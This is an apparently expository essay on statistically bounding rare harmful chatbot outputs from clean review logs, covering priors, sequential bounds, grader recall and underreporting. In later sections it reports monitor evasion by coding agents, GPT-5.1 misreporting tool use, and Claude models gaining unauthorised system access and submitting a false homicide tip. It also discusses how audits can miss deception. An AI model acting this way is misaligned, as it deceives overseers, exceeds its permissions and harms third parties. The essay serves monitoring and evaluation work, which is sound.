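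Imagine 1,000 chatbots, each with a million graded messages. Suppose 990 of them produce harmful outputs at a rate of 5 in a million messages, and the other 10 at a rate of 1 in 100 million. About 7 of the 990 will have clean logs by chance, as will nearly all of the 10. So about 40% of the chatbots with clean logs have a rate above the bound of 3 in a million. The method still stays within its 5% error rate, because it gives a false bound for only about 7 of the 1,000 chatbots. But someone who looks only at the clean logs, as a buyer might, faces a much greater risk of error. If instead 990 chatbots had the lower rate and 10 had the higher one, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the clean logs would come from a chatbot with the higher rate.

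Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives the rule both with and without assumptions about which rates are plausible beforehand. Cook notes that saying p is "probably" less than 3/n requires such assumptions.

We can also interpret the bound without such assumptions, as Eddings proposed in the other letter. A clean log is certain if the true rate is zero and has a 5% chance if the rate equals the exact 95% bound, so a clean log supports zero over the bound by 20 to 1. The ratio is smaller when zero is compared with rates below the bound.

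Kaur similarly compares two rates that might both be realistic. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about which is correct. In the running example, a clean log is 0.61 times as likely at a rate of 1 in a million as at half that rate, but about 150 times less likely at 10 in a million than at 5. A million clean messages are therefore strong evidence about rates well above 3 in a million but weak evidence about rates well below that.

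### Starting from a prior

To calculate the probability that the rate is below some value, we need a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before anyone saw the log. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. The beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient prior for rates. It carries about as much information as having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* clean messages, the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

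People who want a neutral prior often choose the uniform one, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After a clean log, this prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/n, which agrees with the rule of three. Another common choice is Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and near 100%. A clean log makes high rates very unlikely but leaves the extra weight near 0, which lowers the bound to about 1.9/n.

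The chance that the next n messages will all be clean is also different under the two priors, at about 50% for the uniform prior and 71% for Jeffreys' prior. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density of p is about n × e^(−np), and the chance of another n clean messages at rate p is about e^(−np). Integrating their product over p gives about 1/2. For any Beta(a, b) prior with b small compared with n, the chance is about (1/2)^a, and Jeffreys' prior has a = 1/2.

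| Prior | 95% bound per million | Average rate per million | Chance that the next million messages are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 | 0.5 | 71% |

An operator could therefore reduce the bound by more than a third by switching from one "neutral" prior to another. Winkler and colleagues show that a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero if *a* is small enough. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior, one of only two common neutral priors that agree with the rule of three.

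Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge to choose the prior instead of looking for a neutral one. All the symmetric priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, but no radiologist thought that the new contrast agent would injure most patients. They chose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. This prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper bound to 0.11%, compared with a bound of 1.8% from the rule of three.

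They also argue that a high upper bound is not always the cautious choice, because it can make another risk look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. If the rate were that high, Casey would have a 1.8% chance of being ill. A prior based on what experts knew about the test gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised that chance to 5.3%.

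Suppose a chatbot team's grader flags a message after flagging none in the previous million. If the team assumes the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the clean log, it will be too ready to dismiss the flag.

The main objection to an informative prior is that it can influence the result more than the data do. Browne notes that an investigator who is unwilling to use a prior will still want a confidence limit, and Eddings considers it dubious to represent ignorance by a probability distribution. A prior can also contain a hidden assumption. In the contrast-agent example, Beta(0.042, 27.96) implied a chance of about two-thirds that the risk was below 1 in a million before the first patient received the new agent. This optimism comes from the choice of a beta distribution to fit the two stated judgements, and nothing in the record of the old agent, which injured 1,500 patients in a million,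 supports it.

In the published reply to the letters, Winkler asks researchers to show how their results change under other reasonable priors. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues did this by keeping the prior's average at 0.15% and varying its weight from 1 to 5,000 patients. The 95% bound varied a great deal but never exceeded 0.4%. They did not vary the average, the assumption a sceptic would question first.

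The previous version of a chatbot is the obvious source of a prior. If a team uses that version's record to set a prior equivalent to one harmful event in a million messages, Beta(1, 999,999), a clean log of another million messages gives a bound of 1.5 in a million, half the bound without the prior. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the new version resembles the old one, so the team should report the bound both with and without that assumption.

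### What the next million messages may show

Tuyl and colleagues explain that the 3 in the rule of three is an upper bound on the average number of events in n trials. The actual number varies around that average, so some people are mistaken when they read the rule as a forecast that the next n trials will contain at most three events.

In *A New Testing Procedure for the Probability of Rare Events*, Yoshida and Iwasaki forecast how many events will occur in a second sample of the same size when the first had none. If the rate has not changed and the prior is uniform, the chance of exactly y events is about (1/2)^(y+1).

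| Harmful events in the next million messages | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 or more | 6.25% |

So the chance of three events or fewer is 93.75%, slightly short of 95%, and Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for forecasts. In the earlier paper *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (2005), Iwasaki and Yoshida used the possibility of three events in the second sample to remind doctors that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

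They also used the forecast as a test. If the first sample was clean and the second contains four or more events, a regulator should suspect that the rate has risen. This matters for new drugs because doctors tend to choose patients carefully at first, then prescribe more widely if nothing goes wrong, and the risk may grow. A chatbot operator is in a similar position if they start with a small group of invited users and then open the service to everyone.

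But the test misses many real increases. By Yoshida and Iwasaki's formula, it detects a doubled rate only about 20% of the time and a tenfold increase about 68% of the time. Two or three events in the second million could be bad luck or a sign that the chatbot has become much more dangerous.

### A single best estimate

An upper bound is awkward when someone needs a single estimate of the risk, for example to compare two products or add up several risks. The observed rate is zero, which few people would accept as the true risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. In the running example, this is 0.4 in a million.

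Quigley and colleagues want such a number for a good reason. Combining several upper bounds gives an even more pessimistic result, because the rates are unlikely to all be at their limits. But the estimate can mislead, as one of their examples shows. A hospital where 1 in 100 sepsis cases had ended in a preventable death changes its treatment, then sees no such deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, which is too high to show an improvement. The formula gives 0.8%, and they conclude that the risk has fallen. Yet if the risk had stayed at 1%, there would have been a 61% chance of no preventable deaths in 50 patients.

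The second example, about feeding tubes, has the same problem. The old complication rate was 2 in 500 (0.4%), and 125 tubes without a complication give an estimate of 0.32%. But at the old rate, a series of 125 would have had no complications about 61% of the time. Similarly, an operator who replaces one chatbot with another could appear to improve on a known rate of 1 in a million by collecting just over 400,000 clean messages. That would happen about two times in three even if the new chatbot were no safer. The estimate can be useful for planning, but it is not evidence that one product is safer than another.

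### Checking the log every day

An operator who grades messages as they arrive can recalculate the zero-event bound every day without invalidating it, provided they decided in advance when to start counting. In many kinds of statistical testing, repeated checks like this would be a mistake. For example, a researcher who tests a useless drug after every patient, and stops at the first significant result, will find an "effect" much more than 5% of the time.

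Suppose the true rate is 2 in a million. Until the log reaches 1.5 million messages, the bound of 3/n is above the true rate. After that, the bound is too low for as long as the log stays clean. But the log can still be clean at that point only if its first 1.5 million messages were clean, and the chance of that is 5%. So the chance of ever calculating a bound that is too low is at most 5%, however many times we check the log.

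A simulation published by Decision Science News calculated the bound just before the first event, the worst possible moment, in 10,000 sequences for each of three true rates. Almost all the bounds were still above the true rate. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for answers that a language model has not yet given. Its bound holds for all such answers and at every sample size, so a researcher can stop sampling at any time.

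The argument no longer works once a harmful event has occurred. With one event, the exact bound is about 4.7/n, but if an operator keeps recalculating it as events come in, 95% confidence is no longer guaranteed. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference* describes methods, based on an imaginary bet, that allow repeated checks even after events occur.

Suppose a gambler who doubts that the rate is as high as u starts with 1 dollar and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before the review. Each clean message multiplies the money by 1 + λu, and each harmful event multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the true rate is u or higher, the bet does not favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach 20 dollars, the operator can rule out a rate of u or higher with 95% confidence, no matter how many times anyone has checked.

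The freedom to check the logs at any time makes the bound somewhat higher. With a stake of 0.8, the bound is 3.7 in a million after a million messages with no harmful events, and 5.8 in a million if there was one. A single check planned in advance would give bounds of 3.0 and 4.7 in a million, respectively.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses bets like this for a developer who fixes each failure after finding it. The bets give an upper bound on the chance that the next output fails in a way testers have not seen before. That chance falls as testing continues, so the method opens a new bet at every step and divides the starting money among all the bets. On records of real sessions with coding agents, its upper bounds were lower than those from a standard method that is valid for only one check.

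### Choosing the clean record afterwards

Daily checks are safe only because the starting point does not depend on the results. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million messages a day and produces one harmful event per million. Of the about 100 gaps between harmful events each day, about 5 will be longer than 3 million messages. An operator who picks out one of these gaps each day can always report a bound below the true rate.

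An operator can safely start counting on a date that has nothing to do with past events, such as the planned release of a new model. Restarting after every fix is riskier, because each new count has a 5% chance of running long enough to produce a bound that is too low. If the fixes achieve nothing, the chance that at least one of 14 counts will produce such a bound is about 50%.

An operator who wants some choice of starting point can account for it by listing the possible starting points in advance and using the formula for several categories. With 30 possible dates, the bound is 6.4/n, where n counts only the messages since the chosen date.

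Selective publication causes the same problem. Suppose a company reviews a million messages from each of 100 products, and all of them have a true rate of 4 in a million. About two of the logs will be clean by luck. If the company publishes only those, with a bound of 3 in a million, every published bound is too low. A reader who knows that the company reviewed 100 products can use 7.6/n instead, which gives a bound of 7.6 in a million, above the true rate. When separate companies review their own products and only those with clean logs publish, readers don't know how many products to correct for.

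### From a rate to a daily number

Suppose the million messages in the running example are a random sample from a service that answers one billion messages a day. A million messages is less than a minute and a half of average traffic. A rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 harmful events every day, and the clean log does not rule this out. The true number could also be far lower. The estimate is about 1,000 a day using the average rate under the uniform prior and 400 a day using the formula of Quigley and colleagues. To bring the upper bound down to three events a day, reviewers would have to grade a billion messages, a full day of traffic, without finding a harmful one.

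## Correcting for harmful outputs that review missed

The bounds so far assume that the grader catches every harmful event. Real graders miss some, so a log marked clean may still contain harmful events. The share of harmful events that a grader catches is its recall, or sensitivity. If we know the recall, we can correct the bound by dividing it by the recall.

### Dividing the bound by recall

Let p be the rate of harmful events and s the grader's recall. A message leads to a finding only if it produces a harmful event and the grader catches it, which has a chance of ps. The rule of three therefore limits ps, not p, to about 3/n, and the upper bound on p is:

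p ≈ 3/(n × s)

In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 between messages from the same user raised the bound from 3 to 8.7 in a million. A recall of 80% raises it again, to 10.9 in a million.

| Recall | Upper bound per million messages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 |
| 80% | 10.9 |
| 50% | 17.4 |
| 20% | 43.5 |
| 10% | 87 |

The bound of 10.9 in a million is slightly too cautious if the grader's misses are independent. The grader would then have three chances to notice a harmful reply when a user receives three, and the bound would be about 9.5 in a million. But a grader that misses one reply because of the user's slang will probably miss the other two as well, so 10.9 is the safer figure.

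Recall can be much lower than 80%. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. By the rule of three, the gate's recall for such defects is below about 13%. It could be zero, in which case 3/(n × s) is infinite and a clean result from this gate gives no upper bound.

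The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the shopping cart or in how the chatbot confirmed orders. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it marked down brand voice in 113 of the 114 cases. The gate did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. A team that tested only the judge's ability to detect faults would have greatly overestimated the recall of its review, so the recall in the formula has to cover the whole process, from the message to the final count.

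### Measuring recall on known cases

To measure recall, a team gives the grader known harmful exchanges and counts how many it catches. If it catches 80 out of 100, the estimated recall is 80%, but a grader with a true recall of 75% could easily do as well by luck. The exact method for rates gives 97.5% confidence that the recall is at least 71%.

The team now relies on two uncertain numbers, so to keep 95% confidence overall, it can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each. The multiplier in the rule of three then rises from 3 to 3.69, and with a recall of 71% the bound becomes 15.1 in a million.

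| Known cases caught | Lower limit on recall | Upper bound per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 24.1 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | 15.1 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% | 13.8 |

Ten known cases are too few, but going from 100 to 1,000 makes little difference to the bound. Even if the team knew recall was exactly 80%, the bound would still be 13.4 because the chance of error is split.

A Bayesian calculation averages over the plausible values of recall instead of guarding against the low ones. With a uniform prior for the rate of findings and Jeffreys' prior for recall, 80 catches out of 100 give a bound of 10.9 in a million. This is the same as if recall were known to be 80%, because the values above 80% roughly offset those below it. A team can report this bound if it accepts the priors, but should report 15.1 in a million if it wants a guarantee.

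A perfect score on the known cases doesn't prove perfect recall. If the grader catches 20 out of 20, the exact zero-event bound on its miss rate is 13.9%, so its recall could be as low as 86%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for this uncertainty when correcting an automatic scorer's results. It draws 200,000 plausible combinations of the scorer's error rates and the rate being measured, even when the scorer missed none of the known cases. In one comparison between two conditions, the corrected difference could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it was unclear which condition had the higher rate.

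A larger problem is that the known cases may be easier to catch than the real ones. A team with a clean log has no real cases from that log, so it has to write some or borrow them from elsewhere. People who write examples of replies that encourage self-harm tend to write obvious ones. Reusing the grader's own past catches is even worse, because those are cases it can already catch.

Zhang and colleagues found that their judge had some success with faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but did much worse when it had to compare several turns. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. To judge the reply, a grader has to check the earlier turns to see whether the cart contained milk.

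Suppose a grader catches 90% of blatant harmful replies but only 20% of those that become harmful gradually over a conversation. If the team plants only blatant cases, it will measure a recall of 90% and report a bound of 9.7 in a million. If three-quarters of real cases are gradual, the true recall is 37.5% and the bound should be 23 in a million.

Harder planted cases would help. A team could take real conversations with users in crisis and ask clinicians who have not seen the grader's instructions to make the replies subtly harmful. If the graders are human, the team should also mix the planted cases into their ordinary work, since people who know they are being tested may read more carefully.

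Human readers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations independently. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. Together they found 15 genuine defects, and the annotator with fewer flags caught at most 9 of them, or 60%. That annotator's recall was even lower if both missed other defects. A team that measures an automatic grader against one human reader may therefore overestimate the grader's recall, because the test leaves out any defects the human missed.

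### Graders that also raise false alarms

Graders can also flag harmless replies. A grader's specificity is the share of harmless replies it correctly passes. False alarms raise the measured rate of harm and missed cases lower it, so the measured rate can be too high or too low.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same algebra for language-model judges. Let a be the share of replies that the grader flags, s its recall and c its specificity. The flagged replies consist of real cases that it caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

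a = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (a + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies this correction to a classifier that looks for security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills with known answers, it caught 52 of the 63 with flaws and passed 129 of the 137 without. The corrected rate is 26.5%, almost the same as the measured rate, because the missed cases and the false alarms nearly cancelled out.

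False alarms had a much greater effect in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which covers 2,977 incident logs from British police. A language model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the incidents. Adjusting the estimate based on human review of a sample lowered it to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

For very rare harms, the correction is too sensitive to small errors in the grader's measured specificity to be usable. Suppose a grader with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity flags 1,100 of a million messages. The corrected estimate is 125 harmful messages. If the specificity is actually 99.89%, the estimate is zero, and if it is 99.91%, the estimate is 250. A test on 10,000 harmless messages would measure the specificity only to within about 0.03 percentage points, which is three times the error that would reduce the estimate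 to zero.

The estimate can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judges whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. The model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gives a negative rate, which the paper replaces with zero. That zero only means that false alarms could account for all the pairs the model called similar.

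*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction is unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because s + c − 1 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. With a recall of 30% and a specificity of 80%, for example, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged replies becomes ten points in the estimate.

The same paper describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the rate that humans found in a small sample. It then adjusts this rate by some fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full data and its rate on the human-read sample. This adjustment can make the estimate more precise when the judge and the humans tend to agree. It cannot help with a clean log, because if the humans found nothing in their sample and the judge flagged nothing anywhere, all three rates are zero and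 so is the estimate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also fails to give a useful single best estimate from a clean log, because when a is zero it gives zero or less whatever the recall is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. Measuring recall on human-labelled cases provides such data, so the bound of 3/(n × s) still works.

The simplest remedy for false alarms is to have people read everything the grader flags. Reading 1,100 messages is feasible, and once reviewers have removed the false alarms, the team only has to correct for recall. This also removes one reason to set a high threshold for flagging. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes judges built particularly to avoid false positives in severe cases. They found severe "monitor evasion", in which a coding agent weakens the checks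 on its work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset but 0.0% of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the research lab that ran the study. Such judges are well suited to showing that a behaviour occurs, but the near-zero result is weaker evidence that it is rare, because a judge that avoids false alarms usually misses more real cases.

Every correction in this section also assumes that the grader errs at the same rate on the log as on the known cases. A grader tested on one model's replies may do worse on replies from another model with a different style. A team that replaces its chatbot's model should therefore measure the grader's recall again.

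### When a classifier chooses what people read

Few operators can afford to have people read every message, so often a cheap classifier screens them all and people read only what it flags. Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 messages in a log of 10 million. Reviewers read all the flagged messages and a random sample of 20,000 unflagged ones, and find them all harmless.

People have read only 30,000 of the 10 million messages, so the log does not support a bound of 0.3 in a million, which assumes that all 10 million are known to be clean. The 10,000 flagged messages contain no harmful ones if the reviewers read them correctly. For the 9,990,000 unflagged messages, the sample of 20,000 gives an upper bound of 3/20,000, or 150 in a million, so the log may still contain up to about 1,500 harmful messages. If the reviewers catch only 80% of harmful messages, that number rises to about 1,900.

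The team could set a much lower limit if it knew that the classifier flags 90% of harmful messages and that its misses are independent. If the log held two harmful messages, the chance that the classifier missed both would be 1%. The team could then be 95% confident that the log contains at most one harmful message, rather than at most 1,500. The bound on the underlying rate would be 3/(10,000,000 × 0.9), or about 0.33 in a million.

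Whether to believe the higher or the lower number depends on how much we trust the 90% figure. If the classifier learned from explicit examples and the chatbot fails in subtler ways, the classifier may miss every case, so missing two would be no less likely than missing one. The random sample protects against this because it does not depend on the classifier, but reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged messages to lower the upper bound on harmful messages from 1,500 to 100.

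Reviewers can do better by choosing more carefully what to read. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 10 of them. If all 10 replies are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate in crises is still about 26%. The whole log has about 5,000 such messages, so a team that can find them could read every one with a quarter of the effort. If all of those replies were clean, the bound would fall below 0.1%.

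Anthropic carried out a much larger two-stage review in 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or worse severity.

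The July scan missed an incident because it was not among the 141,000 transcripts that the first stage selected. The wider scan caught all four known cases, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the lower limit on its recall is only 47%. The four are also not a random sample of all incidents, because earlier searches had already found them. Reviewing a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would test the first stage.

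### OpenAI's test for new kinds of misbehaviour

A new model may misbehave in ways that no existing definition covers, and recall is hardest to measure for these because nobody knows what the grader should look for. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and also tested whether it showed any new ones. They fixed the rules of the test before looking at the traffic. An automated audit then searched about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic from two weeks in March 2026, and a separate step decided whether any candidate was new. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour.

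Under those rules, a clean audit excludes any new type that occurs in at least 28.6 of every million items. The rule of three would have given a threshold of 3/700,000, or 4.3 in a million. The registered threshold is nearly seven times as high because it rests on weaker assumptions.

The rule of three works only if the audit catches any type that appears even once. Williams and colleagues assumed only that the audit finds every type that appears at least 10 times. They also assumed at most 10 new types and divided the 5% chance of error among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer.

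For rare events in a large sample, the number of appearances follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number μ. The chance of nine or fewer is the sum of the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The solution is μ ≈ 20. A type that appears 20 times on average in 700,000 items has a rate of 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much each contributes.

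| Possible new types | Appearances needed for the audit to find a type | Average appearances at the threshold | Threshold per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 28.6 |

The limit of 10 new types has little effect on the threshold. Raising the limit to 100 would raise the threshold only to about 34 in a million. But the threshold applies to each type separately, so ten new types just below it could together affect almost 286 items in a million.

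The definition of "new" matters more, because a type counts as new only if it fits none of the 20 existing categories. One category, "lying about tools", covers any invented or misreported tool result. If GPT-5.4 had done this in a new and more dangerous way, the test would have counted it as known misbehaviour, and only a change in that category's rate could have revealed it.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent draws from the traffic. Random sampling makes this reasonable for the two weeks in March and the kinds of traffic that OpenAI included. The calculation does not cover a behaviour that first appears in April or occurs only in the business products that the sample left out.

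The analysis depends most on the assumption of perfect recall, which seems unrealistic but isn't necessary to meet the registered standard. Suppose the audit detects each appearance of a new type independently with probability s, and that one detection is enough to alert the researchers. For a type that appears 20 times on average, the chance of missing every appearance is e^(−20s), which is 0.5% when s is about 26%. The audit would therefore still meet the standard if it missed nearly three-quarters of individual cases.

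This reassurance does not hold if the audit misses whole types of behaviour. An auditing model may classify a behaviour as normal, or flag it under the wrong heading, as the coffee brand's judge did with 113 notes. It will then miss the twentieth case for the same reason as the first. If there is a 30% chance that the audit cannot recognise a given new type, the chance of missing that type is at least 30%, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues also warn that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning showing its intent. If that reasoning revealed less, the audit could miss every case of a type.

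The evidence that the audit can find new types comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers retrospectively ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity". One success in one attempt gives a lower limit of 5% on the share of new types that the audit can find.

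Calculator hacking was also fairly easy to find because it was common. In GPT-5.4 it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 12 times the threshold, so a sample of 700,000 would contain almost 250 cases, compared with about 20 for a type at the threshold. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period they studied, but they would not know of any that both their audit and everyone else missed.

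Researchers could test the audit more rigorously by inventing types of misbehaviour that its designers have not seen, inserting at least 10 examples of each into ordinary traffic, and counting how many types the audit finds. If they planted 59 types and the audit found them all, they could be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of similar types. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 0.5% of such types, which is the chance of error that the test allows for each type, they would need to plant about 600 types and the audit would have to find them all.

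The test is still a good model for reporting a clean result because its assumptions are stated precisely enough for others to check. But its threshold is too high to provide much evidence about catastrophic but very rare failures. At a service that answers one billion messages a day, a new type of failure just below the threshold would appear about 28,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

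### A false police tip that took ten weeks to find

Reviewers may also catch a harmful event only after a long delay. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Claude submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website had not given one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general.

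Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude sent it. The police first heard about it from Anthropic on October 7, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

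Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other unintended actions. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact, and it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

These logs came from tests, but the same delay could occur in logs of ordinary use. Anthropic had a record of the false tip for ten weeks during which it could still have said in good faith that it knew of none. Recall therefore depends on how long reviewers have had to find an event. Suppose reviewers in the running example eventually catch 80% of harmful events, but only half of those within two months. For a two-month-old log, recall is then 40%, and the bound is about 22 in a million instead of the 10.9 that 80% recall would give. An operator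 who reports a clean log should give the dates of both the review and the messages.

The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police had the most reason to complain, but they could not have reported the problem any sooner because they did not know the tip existed.

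## When a clean record means that nobody complained

An operator who calls a chatbot's record clean may mean that reviewers read the messages and found nothing, or only that nobody complained. A team that makes the first claim can count the messages it graded and measure what share of the harmful ones it caught. The second claim depends on users to notice a harm, connect it with the chatbot, find out where to complain and take the trouble to do so. Spontaneous reports of drug reactions depend on the same steps, and researchers have measured how often reactions go unreported.

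### How many drug reactions go unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, found 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. Investigators had searched intensively for reactions among hospital or general-practice patients, and Hazell and Shakir calculated the percentage of those reactions that never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

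Later papers sometimes misquote this result. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and about a quarter of the studies found 98% or more, but *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives rates "as high as 94%", as if the median were the maximum. The true share of reactions reported may be even lower than the studies found, because reactions that an intensive search misses probably go unreported too.

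Doctors do not reliably report serious drug reactions more often than others. In general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. Individual studies differ even more. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is an often fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* found formal reports for only 2 of 146 reactions, and cites a study in which five Swedish hospitals had reported 14% of their serious reactions.

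Reports may also fall as a reaction becomes familiar, even if it is just as common, because some health professionals believe they need to report only serious or unexpected reactions. The FDA warns that publicity can increase reports. An operator therefore cannot assume that users will report the same share of events next year as this year.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why professionals do not report these reactions. They sorted the reasons using a list developed from the "seven deadly sins" of underreporting, which William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, described in 1976.

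| Reason | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what to report or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy: no time, no interest, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency: believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity: doubting that anyone can tell whether the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
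| No reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |

Lethargy is probably more common than the table suggests, because professionals who never get round to reporting a reaction may not get round to answering a questionnaire either. In one of these surveys only 16% of the professionals replied, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not reply.

Complacency is a particular danger when relying on a clean record. If doctors believe a drug is safe because they have heard of no problems, they are less likely to suspect it when a patient falls ill, which helps keep the record clean. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change in these attitudes since their previous review in 2009. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades.

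### The upper bound when nobody has complained

Let r be the share of harmful events that somebody reports. It replaces the grader's recall in the formula, so the upper bound is 3/(n × r). If there are no reports for the 1,000,000 messages in the running example, and we treat the messages as independent, the bound is 3 per million divided by r.

| Share of harmful events reported | Source of the share | Upper bound per million messages |
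|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nobody stays silent | 3 |
| 71.6% | Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 4.2 |
| 18% | Upper end of the middle half in Hazell and Shakir | 17 |
| 6% | Median in Hazell and Shakir | 50 |
| 2% | Lower end of the middle half | 150 |
| 0.1% | Assumption | 3,000 |

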